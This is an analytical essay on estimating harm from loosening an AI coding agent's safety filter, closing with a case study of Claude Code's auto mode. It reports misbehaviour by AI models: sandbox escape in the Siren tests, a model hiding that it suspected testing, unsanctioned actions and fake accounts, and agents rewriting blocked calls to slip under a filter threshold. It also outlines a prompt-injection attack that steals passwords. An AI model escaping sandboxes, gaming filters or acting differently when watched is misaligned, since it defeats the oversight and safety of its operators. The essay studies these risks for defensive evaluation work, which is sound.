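Suppose the company plans to test 55, 60, 65 and 70, and the month with sloping releases is its trial. The three lowest score groups had 10, 4 and 2 harms among 1,600, 600 and 160 released calls. The weights differ between groups, so the company calculates an exact limit for each group and adds them up, dividing the 5% equally among the groups:

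| Proposed threshold | Estimated extra harms | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50 | 85 | Continue |
| 60 | 90 | 194 | Continue |
| 65 | 140 | 394 | Stop |

The company can move to 60, which lets 14,000 of the 20,000 calls in the band run. It has no basis for moving to 65, although the estimate of 140 is well below 200. To reconsider 65 later, it should run a new trial with more releases from the third group. That decision would have its own chance of error, so if the company wanted a 5% chance of error across both rounds, it would have to use 2.5% in each. The limit for 60 would then have been about 210, and the company would have stopped at 55.

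The decision also needs a condition for reversing it. After the move to 60, all 14,000 calls run, so the company can count their harms directly. It should expect about 90 a month. It could restore the old filter as soon as the count reaches 125 in any month, or after a single severe harm. If the true rate is 90 a month, the count would reach 125 by chance less than once in 1,000 months. If the true rate is 200, the count would reach 125 after about 19 days.

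The company should require less evidence to reverse the loosening than to approve it, because reversing it by mistake causes some interruptions, while reversing it too late allows more harms. It should also leave a random 5% of sessions under the old filter, so that it can keep measuring the harm that follows blocks and more easily notice if the agent or its users start to behave differently under the new filter. At each stage, it should wait the agreed time for harms to appear before starting the next stage.

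## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the log

The company's limit of 200 harms a month covers events common enough to count, such as deleted files and broken services. The company also worries about much rarer disasters, such as a call that publishes a customer database. It kept the calls it recognized as most dangerous out of the random release, but some of the others might also publish a customer database. Suppose that none of the 1,000 released calls did.

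If a call causes such a disaster with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent releases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 releases the limit is 0.3%, so the log can't rule out 60 disasters a month. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million releases without a disaster. That would take 250 years at 1,000 a month, and still more than 12 years if the company ran every request in the released band.

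Waymo had the same problem when testing its self-driving cars. Schwall and colleagues found no collision with a 10% or higher risk of serious injury in 6.1 million miles of test driving, which rules out only rates above about one such collision per 2 million miles.

### Average and worst-case losses

Two changes can have the same average harm even if one causes many small harms and the other causes a few enormous ones. Suppose the company is comparing two changes, each of which would release 20,000 calls a month. With the first, 0.8% of the calls do $1,000 of damage each. With the second, 8 calls in a million do $1 million of damage each. Both changes cause an average of $160,000 of damage a month.

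A tail measure looks only at the bad cases. A common one is the expected loss in the worst 1% of cases, also called expected shortfall:

$$\text{ES}_{1\%} = \mathbb{E}[\,L \mid L \text{ is among the worst } 1\%\,],$$

where $L$ is the loss. In the worst 1% of months, the first change costs about 195,000 dollars and the second about 2.1 million.

The company has to look at the worst 1% of months rather than the worst 1% of calls. Fewer than 1% of calls do any damage, so the worst 1% of calls contains all the losses, and its average loss is the average over all calls multiplied by 100. Measured that way, both changes would come out at 800 dollars per call.

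A tail measure also can't make up for missing data. With the second change, more than 99% of trials of 1,000 releases would contain no damage.

### Near misses and minor harms

Minor harms and near misses are much more common than disasters, so an operator can learn about them sooner. They are a good proxy for disasters if the same mistake causes both and the severity of the result depends on luck. If 5 of the 1,000 released calls delete the wrong folder, and one folder in 500 has no backup, the company could estimate that one call in 100,000 permanently destroys data, or about one every five months if the whole band ran.

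This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to delete the wrong folder whether or not a backup exists. Neglected projects may well have both confusing folders and no backups. If wrong deletions are five times as likely where there is no backup, the true rate is five times the calculated rate. The calculation also does not cover leaked passwords, which have other causes.

Waymo's results show how poorly a stand-in can predict severe harm. Schwall and colleagues' real contacts, mostly bumps from behind, are little help in predicting crashes like the simulated one with a wrong-way driver. About one in six of their 47 real and simulated contacts was severe enough to set off an airbag. Applying that share to the 20 contacts in Waymo's first million driverless miles would predict more than three such crashes per million miles, over ten times the rate Waymo later reported. The cars,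 software and roads had changed too, but a stand-in is useful only if its link to severe harm holds despite such changes.

A more formal version of the idea moves through increasing levels of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to estimate how often prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations with results at least as bad, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each level, four levels reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This works because a very long answer is an extreme version of a long one, but a published database may not be an extreme version of anything in the log. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as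 rates in real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment:

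1. Estimate $p$ for each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful reply.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

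Here is a simplified example that uses two points instead of ten:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold step multiplies the logarithm of the probability by two thirds. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably produce no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries.

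Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third of all forecasts were too low.

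Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

An operator may care more about the chance of at least one harmful reply among $n$ prompts, which is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. With 1,000 test prompts, forecasts of this chance were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

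The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Even when they do, the test may be too small to include the most dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from the WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

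The forecast is too low when risk rises faster toward the extreme than the fitted line does, or when a rare and especially risky kind of prompt is missing from the test. The coding-agent company would have the second problem if it extrapolated from calls scoring below 50, where changes to access rights are rare and harmless.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But the company would have to retrain its agent and collect a new log before loosening the filter.

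### Making rare outputs common

An evaluator can avoid extrapolating by sampling from a distribution in which harmful outputs are common, then using importance weights to correct for the oversampling. The evaluator can choose this distribution, whereas the company's earlier weights applied to a log it already had.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this problem because some behavior might be unacceptable even once in a deployment. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes its first experiments, published as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The experiments tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about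 65,000 times.

Two methods used importance sampling. One made input tokens more likely if they tended to raise the target's score. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favored inputs with high scores, which let it find tokens that matter only in combination. A third method split the model's internal activations into two parts, recombined the parts from different inputs, and counted how many combinations would produce the target, without searching for a harmful input. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent.

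Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it needs to find at least one input that triggers the behavior. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, extended importance sampling to full replies. They hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's own randomness leads to a harmful reply:

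1. Find the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples. Adding this difference while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely, a technique called activation steering.
2. Keep the steered model close to the original by mixing their next-token probabilities, or by steering only the first few tokens.
3. Use some of the prompts to choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
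4. Sample replies from the steered model, let a judge model label them, and give each harmful one its importance weight, with the original model as the target.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the steered model once in 10. Among 500 steered replies, about 50 would be harmful, with an average weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is $(50 \times 1/1{,}000)/500$, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, the evaluator would most likely see no harmful ones.

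In tests on five models and 313 harmful requests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator therefore needs estimates for many realistic prompts.

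*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favorable picture of the steering method, comparing it with a new method that samples only from the original model. The new method pauses at intervals to copy promising partial replies and drop some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The table gives errors for three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column gives the typical error from chance alone if each run used 1,024 ordinary replies.

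| Request | Harmful replies | Steering | Weighted ensemble | Ordinary sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly beats ordinary sampling here, probably because these harms aren't very rare. The test may also be unfair to steering, since the steered model gave harmful replies no more often than the original model for the first two requests. The weighted ensemble also has the advantage that its samples remain useful if the definition of harm widens. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition in a separate test, the steering method's error rose from 3% to 58%, because its samples focused on the old definition.

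A sampling model can also miss some of the ways a harm can happen. Suppose half of all harmful replies take a form that steering doesn't make more common. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of these, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. The effective sample size won't show this error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent it by training the sampling model to produce the event while penalizing it for drifting from the original model.

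Yang and colleagues tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the main setting, the event was the appearance of a particular token. For GPT-2 events in that setting rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate, using 128 samples after training. The other events were profanity and combinations of tokens, and the models were small. They chose simple events because the true rates are easier to establish. Measuring the rate of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion samples.

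Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer tends to refuse, measure how often the blends comply, and extend the trend to the original model. For example, if a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 60% complies 1% of the time, the forecast for the original is 1 in 10,000.

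The 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests, a narrower task than estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and forecast which of them it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. They scored only how well the forecasts ranked the requests, so forecasts that were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. An operator could use the method to choose which requests to investigate, but would need to test it further before relying on the rates.

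### From a model's outputs to real harm

These methods estimate how often a model produces an output, but the company needs to know how often real damage would follow from the looser filter. For a particular kind of disaster,

$$\text{extra disasters} = \text{calls} \times \Pr(\text{proposed}) \times \Pr(\text{in band} \mid \text{proposed}) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{runs}).$$

Suppose the agent tries to upload a customer database once in 10 million calls. At 1 million calls a month, that is 0.1 attempts a month. If 20% of the attempts score at least 50 but below 70, the looser filter lets through 0.02 a month. If half of those succeed, the company can expect one successful upload about every eight years.

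Importance sampling can help with the first two probabilities, because the company can score the sampled calls with its filter. To estimate the third, it needs a sandbox or knowledge of its network. If it has neither, it can assume that every upload succeeds, which gives an estimate of about one disaster every four years.

The calculation also requires realistic starting points, such as contexts from the company's own log. Most of the tests above used single replies, whereas an agent may need to make a dozen calls and read their results before it makes the dangerous one. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they have not tested it, and it requires multiplying weights across turns and simulating a user. The steering method also requires access to the model's parameters, which companies that rent their model usually don't have.

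### Changes that should not depend on an estimate

Suppose the company would accept at most one published customer database per century. To show by random release that the new filter meets this standard, it would need 72 million releases without a published database, or 300 years of running the whole band. A model-based method could produce an estimate that low in a week, but the company couldn't check it. The company should therefore not loosen a safeguard based on an estimate if a single failure would be both severe and irreversible.

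The same applies if an attacker can influence what the agent reads. An estimate describes only the inputs in the test, but an attacker who finds one web page that makes the agent leak a password can use it thousands of times. The company should also keep blocking calls that switch off logging or change the filter's settings, because after such a call the company could no longer count the harms.

Before it considers loosening the filter for these cases, the company should limit the damage a call can do. It could move deleted files to a folder the agent can't empty for 30 days, or give the agent credentials that can't read customer data. If those barriers work, a wrong deletion becomes an ordinary harm the company can count. The company could then start testing the deletions among the 2,000 calls it left out of the random release, while still blocking the uploads.

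## When behavior changes after the safeguard is loosened

The upper limits in the company's decision rule allow for bad luck in which calls it released, but not for distribution shift, where next month's tasks, agent or people differ from those in the log. When that happens, the true harm rate can exceed a 95% limit far more than 5% of the time. The company has little room for this, because its upper limit for a threshold of 60 was 194 harms a month, and a rise of just over 3% would take that figure past 200.

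Changes in behavior caused by loosening the filter are harder to forecast from data recorded beforehand than changes that would have happened anyway.

### A different mix of tasks

Suppose the 20,000 calls in the released band come from two kinds of work, and the company released 5% of each:

| Kind of work | Calls in the band | Released | Harms seen | Harm rate | Harms if all ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
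| Test systems | 16,000 | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 80 |
| Production systems | 4,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 80 |

If the share of production work rises from 20% to 50%, the band will cause 250 harms a month instead of 160, even though neither harm rate has changed. The company can forecast this from the old log by multiplying each importance weight by the new share of that kind of work, divided by its old share:

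$$w_i' = w_i \times \frac{p_{\text{new}}(c_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(c_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is the kind of work in record $i$. A harm on a test system now counts $20 \times 0.5/0.8 = 12.5$ times, and a harm on a production system counts $20 \times 0.5/0.2 = 50$ times. The total is $4 \times 12.5 + 4 \times 50 = 250$. The standard error rises from 55 to about 100, because 200 of the 250 now come from four harms.

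The filter scores every proposed call, including those it blocks, so the company can read the current mix from last week's log without waiting for outcomes. If production work makes up a share $q$ of the band, the forecast is $100 + 300q$ harms a month, which reaches the limit of 200 when $q$ is one third. Even with the original mix, the forecast would also reach the limit if the band grew from 20,000 calls to 25,000.

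Reweighting assumes that the harm rate for each kind of work stays the same. It also can't estimate harm from kinds of work missing from the log, such as payroll work that the agent first takes on after the log ends.

When the future mix of calls is uncertain, an operator can use distributionally robust evaluation, which finds the worst result among all mixes reasonably close to the logged one. If a share $\rho$ of the calls moves from test systems to production systems, the forecast is $160 + 300\rho$, so the company stays within its limit as long as the shift is at most 13 percentage points. If the production share has never moved by more than 8 points in four months, and the future resembles the past, the worst case over the next four months is 184.

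*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) extends this idea to long sequences of decisions. One of its examples is a medicine tested on young, healthy people and later given to the elderly. For each state, the method considers every distribution of actions and next states within a chosen distance of the logged one. The distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far, so swapping one outcome for a similar one counts as a small change. The method then finds the lowest and highest values that any distribution in the set could produce, and the company needs the highest because it is measuring harm.

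The theory requires a limited number of states and a logging policy that visits all of them, so it is as hard to apply to coding agents as visit ratios are. Someone also has to choose the distance. If the company chose one large enough to allow for a complete move to production work, the worst case would be 400 harms a month, and the company would never loosen the safeguard.

### A different agent

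An operator may also replace the model behind its agent and leave the filter alone. Anthropic's results from November 2026 suggest how much this can matter. In more than 1,800 scenarios, its researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used material from outside it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives these rates:

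| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The highest rate is more than 12 times the lowest. If harm rates in the band differed as much, a forecast of 160 harms a month based on a log of Mythos 5.2 would rise to about 2,000 for Mythos 5. The newer models did better here, but a company that switches to a cheaper model or another supplier could see its rate rise.

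*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second test, which gives each model routine tasks and puts something useful just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but what they did next mainly changed. According to Faisal, in 25.8% of scenarios Mythos 5 used what it found in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. An operator that counted only attempts to leave the sandbox would have missed most of this improvement.

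These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models and run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so they don't estimate harm in ordinary use. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has not fully worked out why the newer models improved. An operator therefore can't assume that the next version will keep the improvement.

Newer versions can also be better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When working as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

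A change in instructions can matter as much as a change in model. In the Siren test, describing the sandbox and listing six rules made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed it by at most 6 points. An engineer who adds "you have full control of this machine" to the agent's instructions has therefore changed the target policy, and the old forecast may no longer apply.

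The company can hold the model and instructions fixed during a trial, but perhaps not for long. A one-month trial followed by a 60-day wait for harms to appear takes about 13 weeks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and Mythos 5.2 was out ten weeks later. A company that always moved to the latest version would have changed agents before finishing the measurement.

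When the model and the filter change together, the log becomes hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. But an operator who saw a similar drop couldn't tell from the count alone whether the filter had become more accurate, had started to miss more, or was receiving safer requests.

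Even if the filter stays the same, a new model with fewer blocked calls can be more dangerous. If it proposed 10,000 calls in the band and 2% of them would do harm, running them would cause 200 harms a month, compared with 160 from the old model's 20,000 calls. The company should therefore repeat the random release for each new version. Before any real call runs, it can replay old sessions with the new model to check for obvious problems.

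### An agent that suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version, Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing without writing this down. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity, which most operators can't do.

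Suppose an agent suspects a test in 29% of test sessions but never in real work, and does no harm when it suspects one. If it is otherwise equally dangerous in both settings, the test would detect only 71% of the real harm, and an estimate of 160 would have to be raised to about 225. The true correction could be smaller or larger. It would be larger if the agent is most suspicious in the situations where it would otherwise do harm.

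The same uncertainty affects comparisons between model versions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

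Random release in real sessions largely avoids this problem, because the work is real. The company should make a released call look like any other allowed call, with no special message or delay. An agent that has seen the filter block similar calls may still notice that one got through, so the company should also check whether the agent behaves differently afterward.

### Users who check less or ask for more

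Users prevent some harm by stopping the agent in time. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 released calls were heading for harm, and users stopped 4 of them. The log then contains 8 harms, and the forecast is 160. If users later check half as often, they will stop only 2 of every 12, and the forecast becomes 200. If they don't check at all, it becomes 240. The company can do this calculation only if it records when users interrupt the agent or undo its work.

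A looser filter could make users more careful or less careful. Each block draws attention to what the agent is doing, so people may check on it less often when there are fewer blocks. After a few quiet weeks, they may also start to give the agent riskier work. But users who know the filter is looser may check more carefully. Psychologists and economists call this kind of adjustment risk compensation, and road-safety researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much drivers offset the benefits of safer cars by driving less carefully.

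The company can watch for these changes in behavior without waiting for harm. It can track how often users open the agent's changes before accepting them, how often they interrupt it, and what share of their requests involve production systems. If interruptions fall by half while the agent's proposals stay the same, users are probably checking less, and the company should recalculate the forecast as above. It could also require users to review a few kinds of risky work, so that the most important checks don't depend on habit.

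### Attackers and others who adapt to the rule

A log from a strict filter may contain no attacks of a certain kind because they weren't worth trying. Suppose an attacker can plant instructions on a web page that lead the agent to send out a password. Each attempt costs the attacker 50 dollars, and a stolen password is worth 1,000. The agent's call to send the password scores about 60 and succeeds 30% of the time if it runs.

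| Share of calls in the band that run | Attacker's expected gain per attempt | Worth the 50 dollars? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (current filter) | $0 | No |
| 5% (random release) | $15 | No |
| 25% | $75 | Yes |
| 100% (looser filter) | $300 | Yes |

The attacks begin only when the released share rises above about 17%, so a 5% release would give no sign of them, however long it ran. The company therefore can't estimate the harm rate under full release by scaling up the result of a small trial.

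Few methods for off-policy evaluation account for people changing their behavior in response to the policy. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* for cases such as bank loans, where applicants may change their finances to qualify. Other methods assume that the analyst knows how the population will shift, or can confine the shift to a fixed set. Neither assumption works in such cases, because each policy would lead to a different population. The company would therefore need separate forecasts of what people will try at a threshold of 60 and at a threshold of 70.

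In their method, the bank gives each refused applicant several suggested changes, along with the chance of approval after each. The applicant picks the option with the highest chance of approval minus the cost of making the change, or changes nothing. The bank then proceeds as follows:

1. Use each choice to narrow down how costly the applicant finds change. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of approval, and a change of size 2 would raise it to 60%. If the applicant makes the change, the cost per unit must be less than 0.2.
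2. Fit a distribution of these costs across applicants, depending on their original finances.
3. Use the distribution to predict which changes applicants would make under the new policy.
4. Put the predictions into a doubly robust estimator. Its weights now reflect both the new decisions and the applicants' new choices.

In tests with up to 11,000 simulated applicants, the estimates approached the true value as the data grew, while those from a version with wrong assumptions about costs remained inaccurate. A second test started from real German credit records, but most of the applicants were artificial, and so were their responses and the bank's profits. We therefore don't know how well the method predicts real people's behavior.

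The method works because the bank sees each applicant's details before and after the change. An agent's log can contain similar pairs, since an agent often rewrites a call after a block. Suppose 5,000 calls a month score 70 or above, and under the looser filter the agent would rewrite 10% of them to score just under 70. If a tenth of the 500 calls this adds to the band did harm, loosening the filter would cause another 50 harms a month. The original forecast left these out because it assumed that calls scoring 70 or above stay blocked. The company can look for this behavior around the current threshold by counting how often the agent rewrites a blocked call to score below 50.

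The bank's model fits attackers less well because Vo and colleagues assume that people choose only among the options they are offered, and an attacker will look for others. A company also shouldn't explain to attackers how to get past its filter. It can instead tell a team of testers the new threshold and ask them to get harmful calls past the filter in a sandbox. This would show which attacks are possible, but not how many people will try them.

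### What a small release can miss

Users can respond to full release in ways that a small trial won't show. Suppose they have stopped asking the agent to change access rights because the filter blocks most of these requests. Under a 5% release, 19 out of 20 still fail, so users have no reason to start asking again. In the earlier example, the band contained 200 such changes a month, of which 40 would do harm. If the looser filter led users to ask twice as often, total harms would rise from 160 a month to 200.

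The company could learn more by giving the looser filter to 5% of its teams, instead of releasing 5% of calls everywhere. Each of those teams would see the full change for several months and could adapt to it. But as with one draw per project, there would be fewer independent cases, so one team with risky habits could dominate the result. Attackers would also still face the old filter at 95% of teams.

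Releasing different shares of the blocked calls can show whether the rate of harm depends on how many are released. If harm per released call is 0.8% when 5% are released and 1.2% when 25% are, something changes as releases become more common, and the company shouldn't assume that the rate will stay at 1.2% when all of them are released. Loosening the filter in stages can also reveal such a change.

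The existing log can help predict changes that resemble earlier ones. Monthly records show trends in volume and in the mix of work. Records from earlier versions of the agent show how much a new model has changed the harm rate before, at least among calls that score below 50. Earlier rule changes are even more useful because they show how people responded to a looser filter. Suppose the company raised its threshold from 45 to 50 last year, and calls between those scores then grew by 15%. Calls below 45 grew by 5% over the same months, so the looser rule probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the growth.

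Logs can't show how people will respond to an opportunity they have never had, how an unreleased model will behave, or what users will ask for once the agent can do something new.

### Setting a margin and an expiry date

The company can turn this evidence into a margin by estimating how much each likely shift would multiply the harm:

| Shift | Basis | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More calls in the band | Growth after the last rule change | 1.10 |
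| More production work | Largest four-month shift, 8 points (160 to 184 harms) | 1.15 |
| Less checking by users | Half as many interruptions (160 to 200 harms) | 1.25 |
| All three together | | 1.58 |

It then multiplies its upper limits by 1.58. The limit for a threshold of 55 rises from 85 to about 134, which still passes. The limit for 60 rises from 194 to about 307, which fails. The company should therefore start at 55 and wait for data from that step before going further. The factors are rough, and multiplying them assumes that all three shifts happen at once, but this is more plausible than assuming that none of them happens, as a margin of zero would.

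Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

An estimate's expiry date should depend on how quickly the allowance could run out. If production work gains 2 points a month, the 8-point allowance lasts four months, counted from when the company collected the data rather than when it finished the analysis. For a trial that ran through April, the four months run from mid-April to mid-August. The company has to wait until the end of June for harms to appear, so it can rely on the estimate for about six weeks.

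Some events should end the estimate at once, because no reasonable factor covers them:

- a new model, new instructions or a new tool for the agent
- a retrained scoring model
- a production share above 28%, or growth in the band of more than 10%
- any sign that attackers have found a way through the filter

After the company loosens the filter, it can update the estimate by counting what the newly allowed calls do. It should set the filter to return to the old threshold automatically on the expiry date unless someone has reviewed those counts and approved an extension. Otherwise, a rule that the company justified with one month of data could stay in force for years.

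## Judging a real case: Claude Code's permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers so that a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether its coding agent, Claude Code, may take a risky action. Anthropic's published tests are good evidence that the classifier catches more of the plainly dangerous commands than a typical user does. They don't show how much harm the change adds or prevents in real use, which is what a log-based estimate would forecast.

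### What changed

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with the two-stage classifier described earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on March 24 and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

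The change is a loosening in that it removes a human check. The released band is the set of actions that a user would have refused but auto mode allows. Some of these never reach the classifier, because auto mode allows most file edits inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that users can inspect them later through version control.

In other ways auto mode is stricter. The classifier blocks some commands that users would have approved, and auto mode suspends the broadest exceptions users have written. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. But people who had chosen a different starting mode keep it unless they accept an offer to switch. The new default therefore mainly affects people who were still seeing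 prompts, and it removes that check.

### How well users check

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If 3% of prompts were dangerous and users refused exactly those, their approval rate would also be 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything, but plans may give them more to disagree with than permission prompts do.

Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic also checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands:

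| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The released band contains only the 6 dangerous commands that a tester refused and the classifier allowed. By comparison, the classifier stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had allowed.

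Chance can't explain a gap this large. It is less clear that the testers behaved like real users. They had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. They also lacked a real user's knowledge of what the request was meant to do. A developer who asked the agent to tidy up old branches, for example, knows which branches matter. The experiment used obviously dangerous commands, where this knowledge helps least.

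The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the decline could have another cause. For example, if hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that reached 50.

Users can also stop an agent by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. New and experienced users differ in other ways too, so we can't tell whether seeing fewer prompts makes people interrupt more. If it does, auto mode keeps some of the human oversight that prompts provided.

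To turn the testers' results into a forecast, Anthropic would need to know how often the agent proposes dangerous commands. If this happens $D$ times a month, and all of them resemble the planted ones, then

$$\text{harms with manual approval} = 0.864\,D_{\text{manual}}, \qquad \text{harms with the classifier} = 0.110\,D_{\text{auto}}.$$

The experiment measures the two miss rates but not $D$, because the vendor planted exactly one dangerous command per session. $D$ may be larger in auto mode, where the agent works for longer without stopping, but it would have to be nearly eight times as large before the classifier led to more harm than the testers' approvals. For comparison, Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review.

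The result is different for careful users. For someone who misses 5% of dangerous commands, switching to a classifier that misses 11% would roughly double the harm.

### Harm in real sessions

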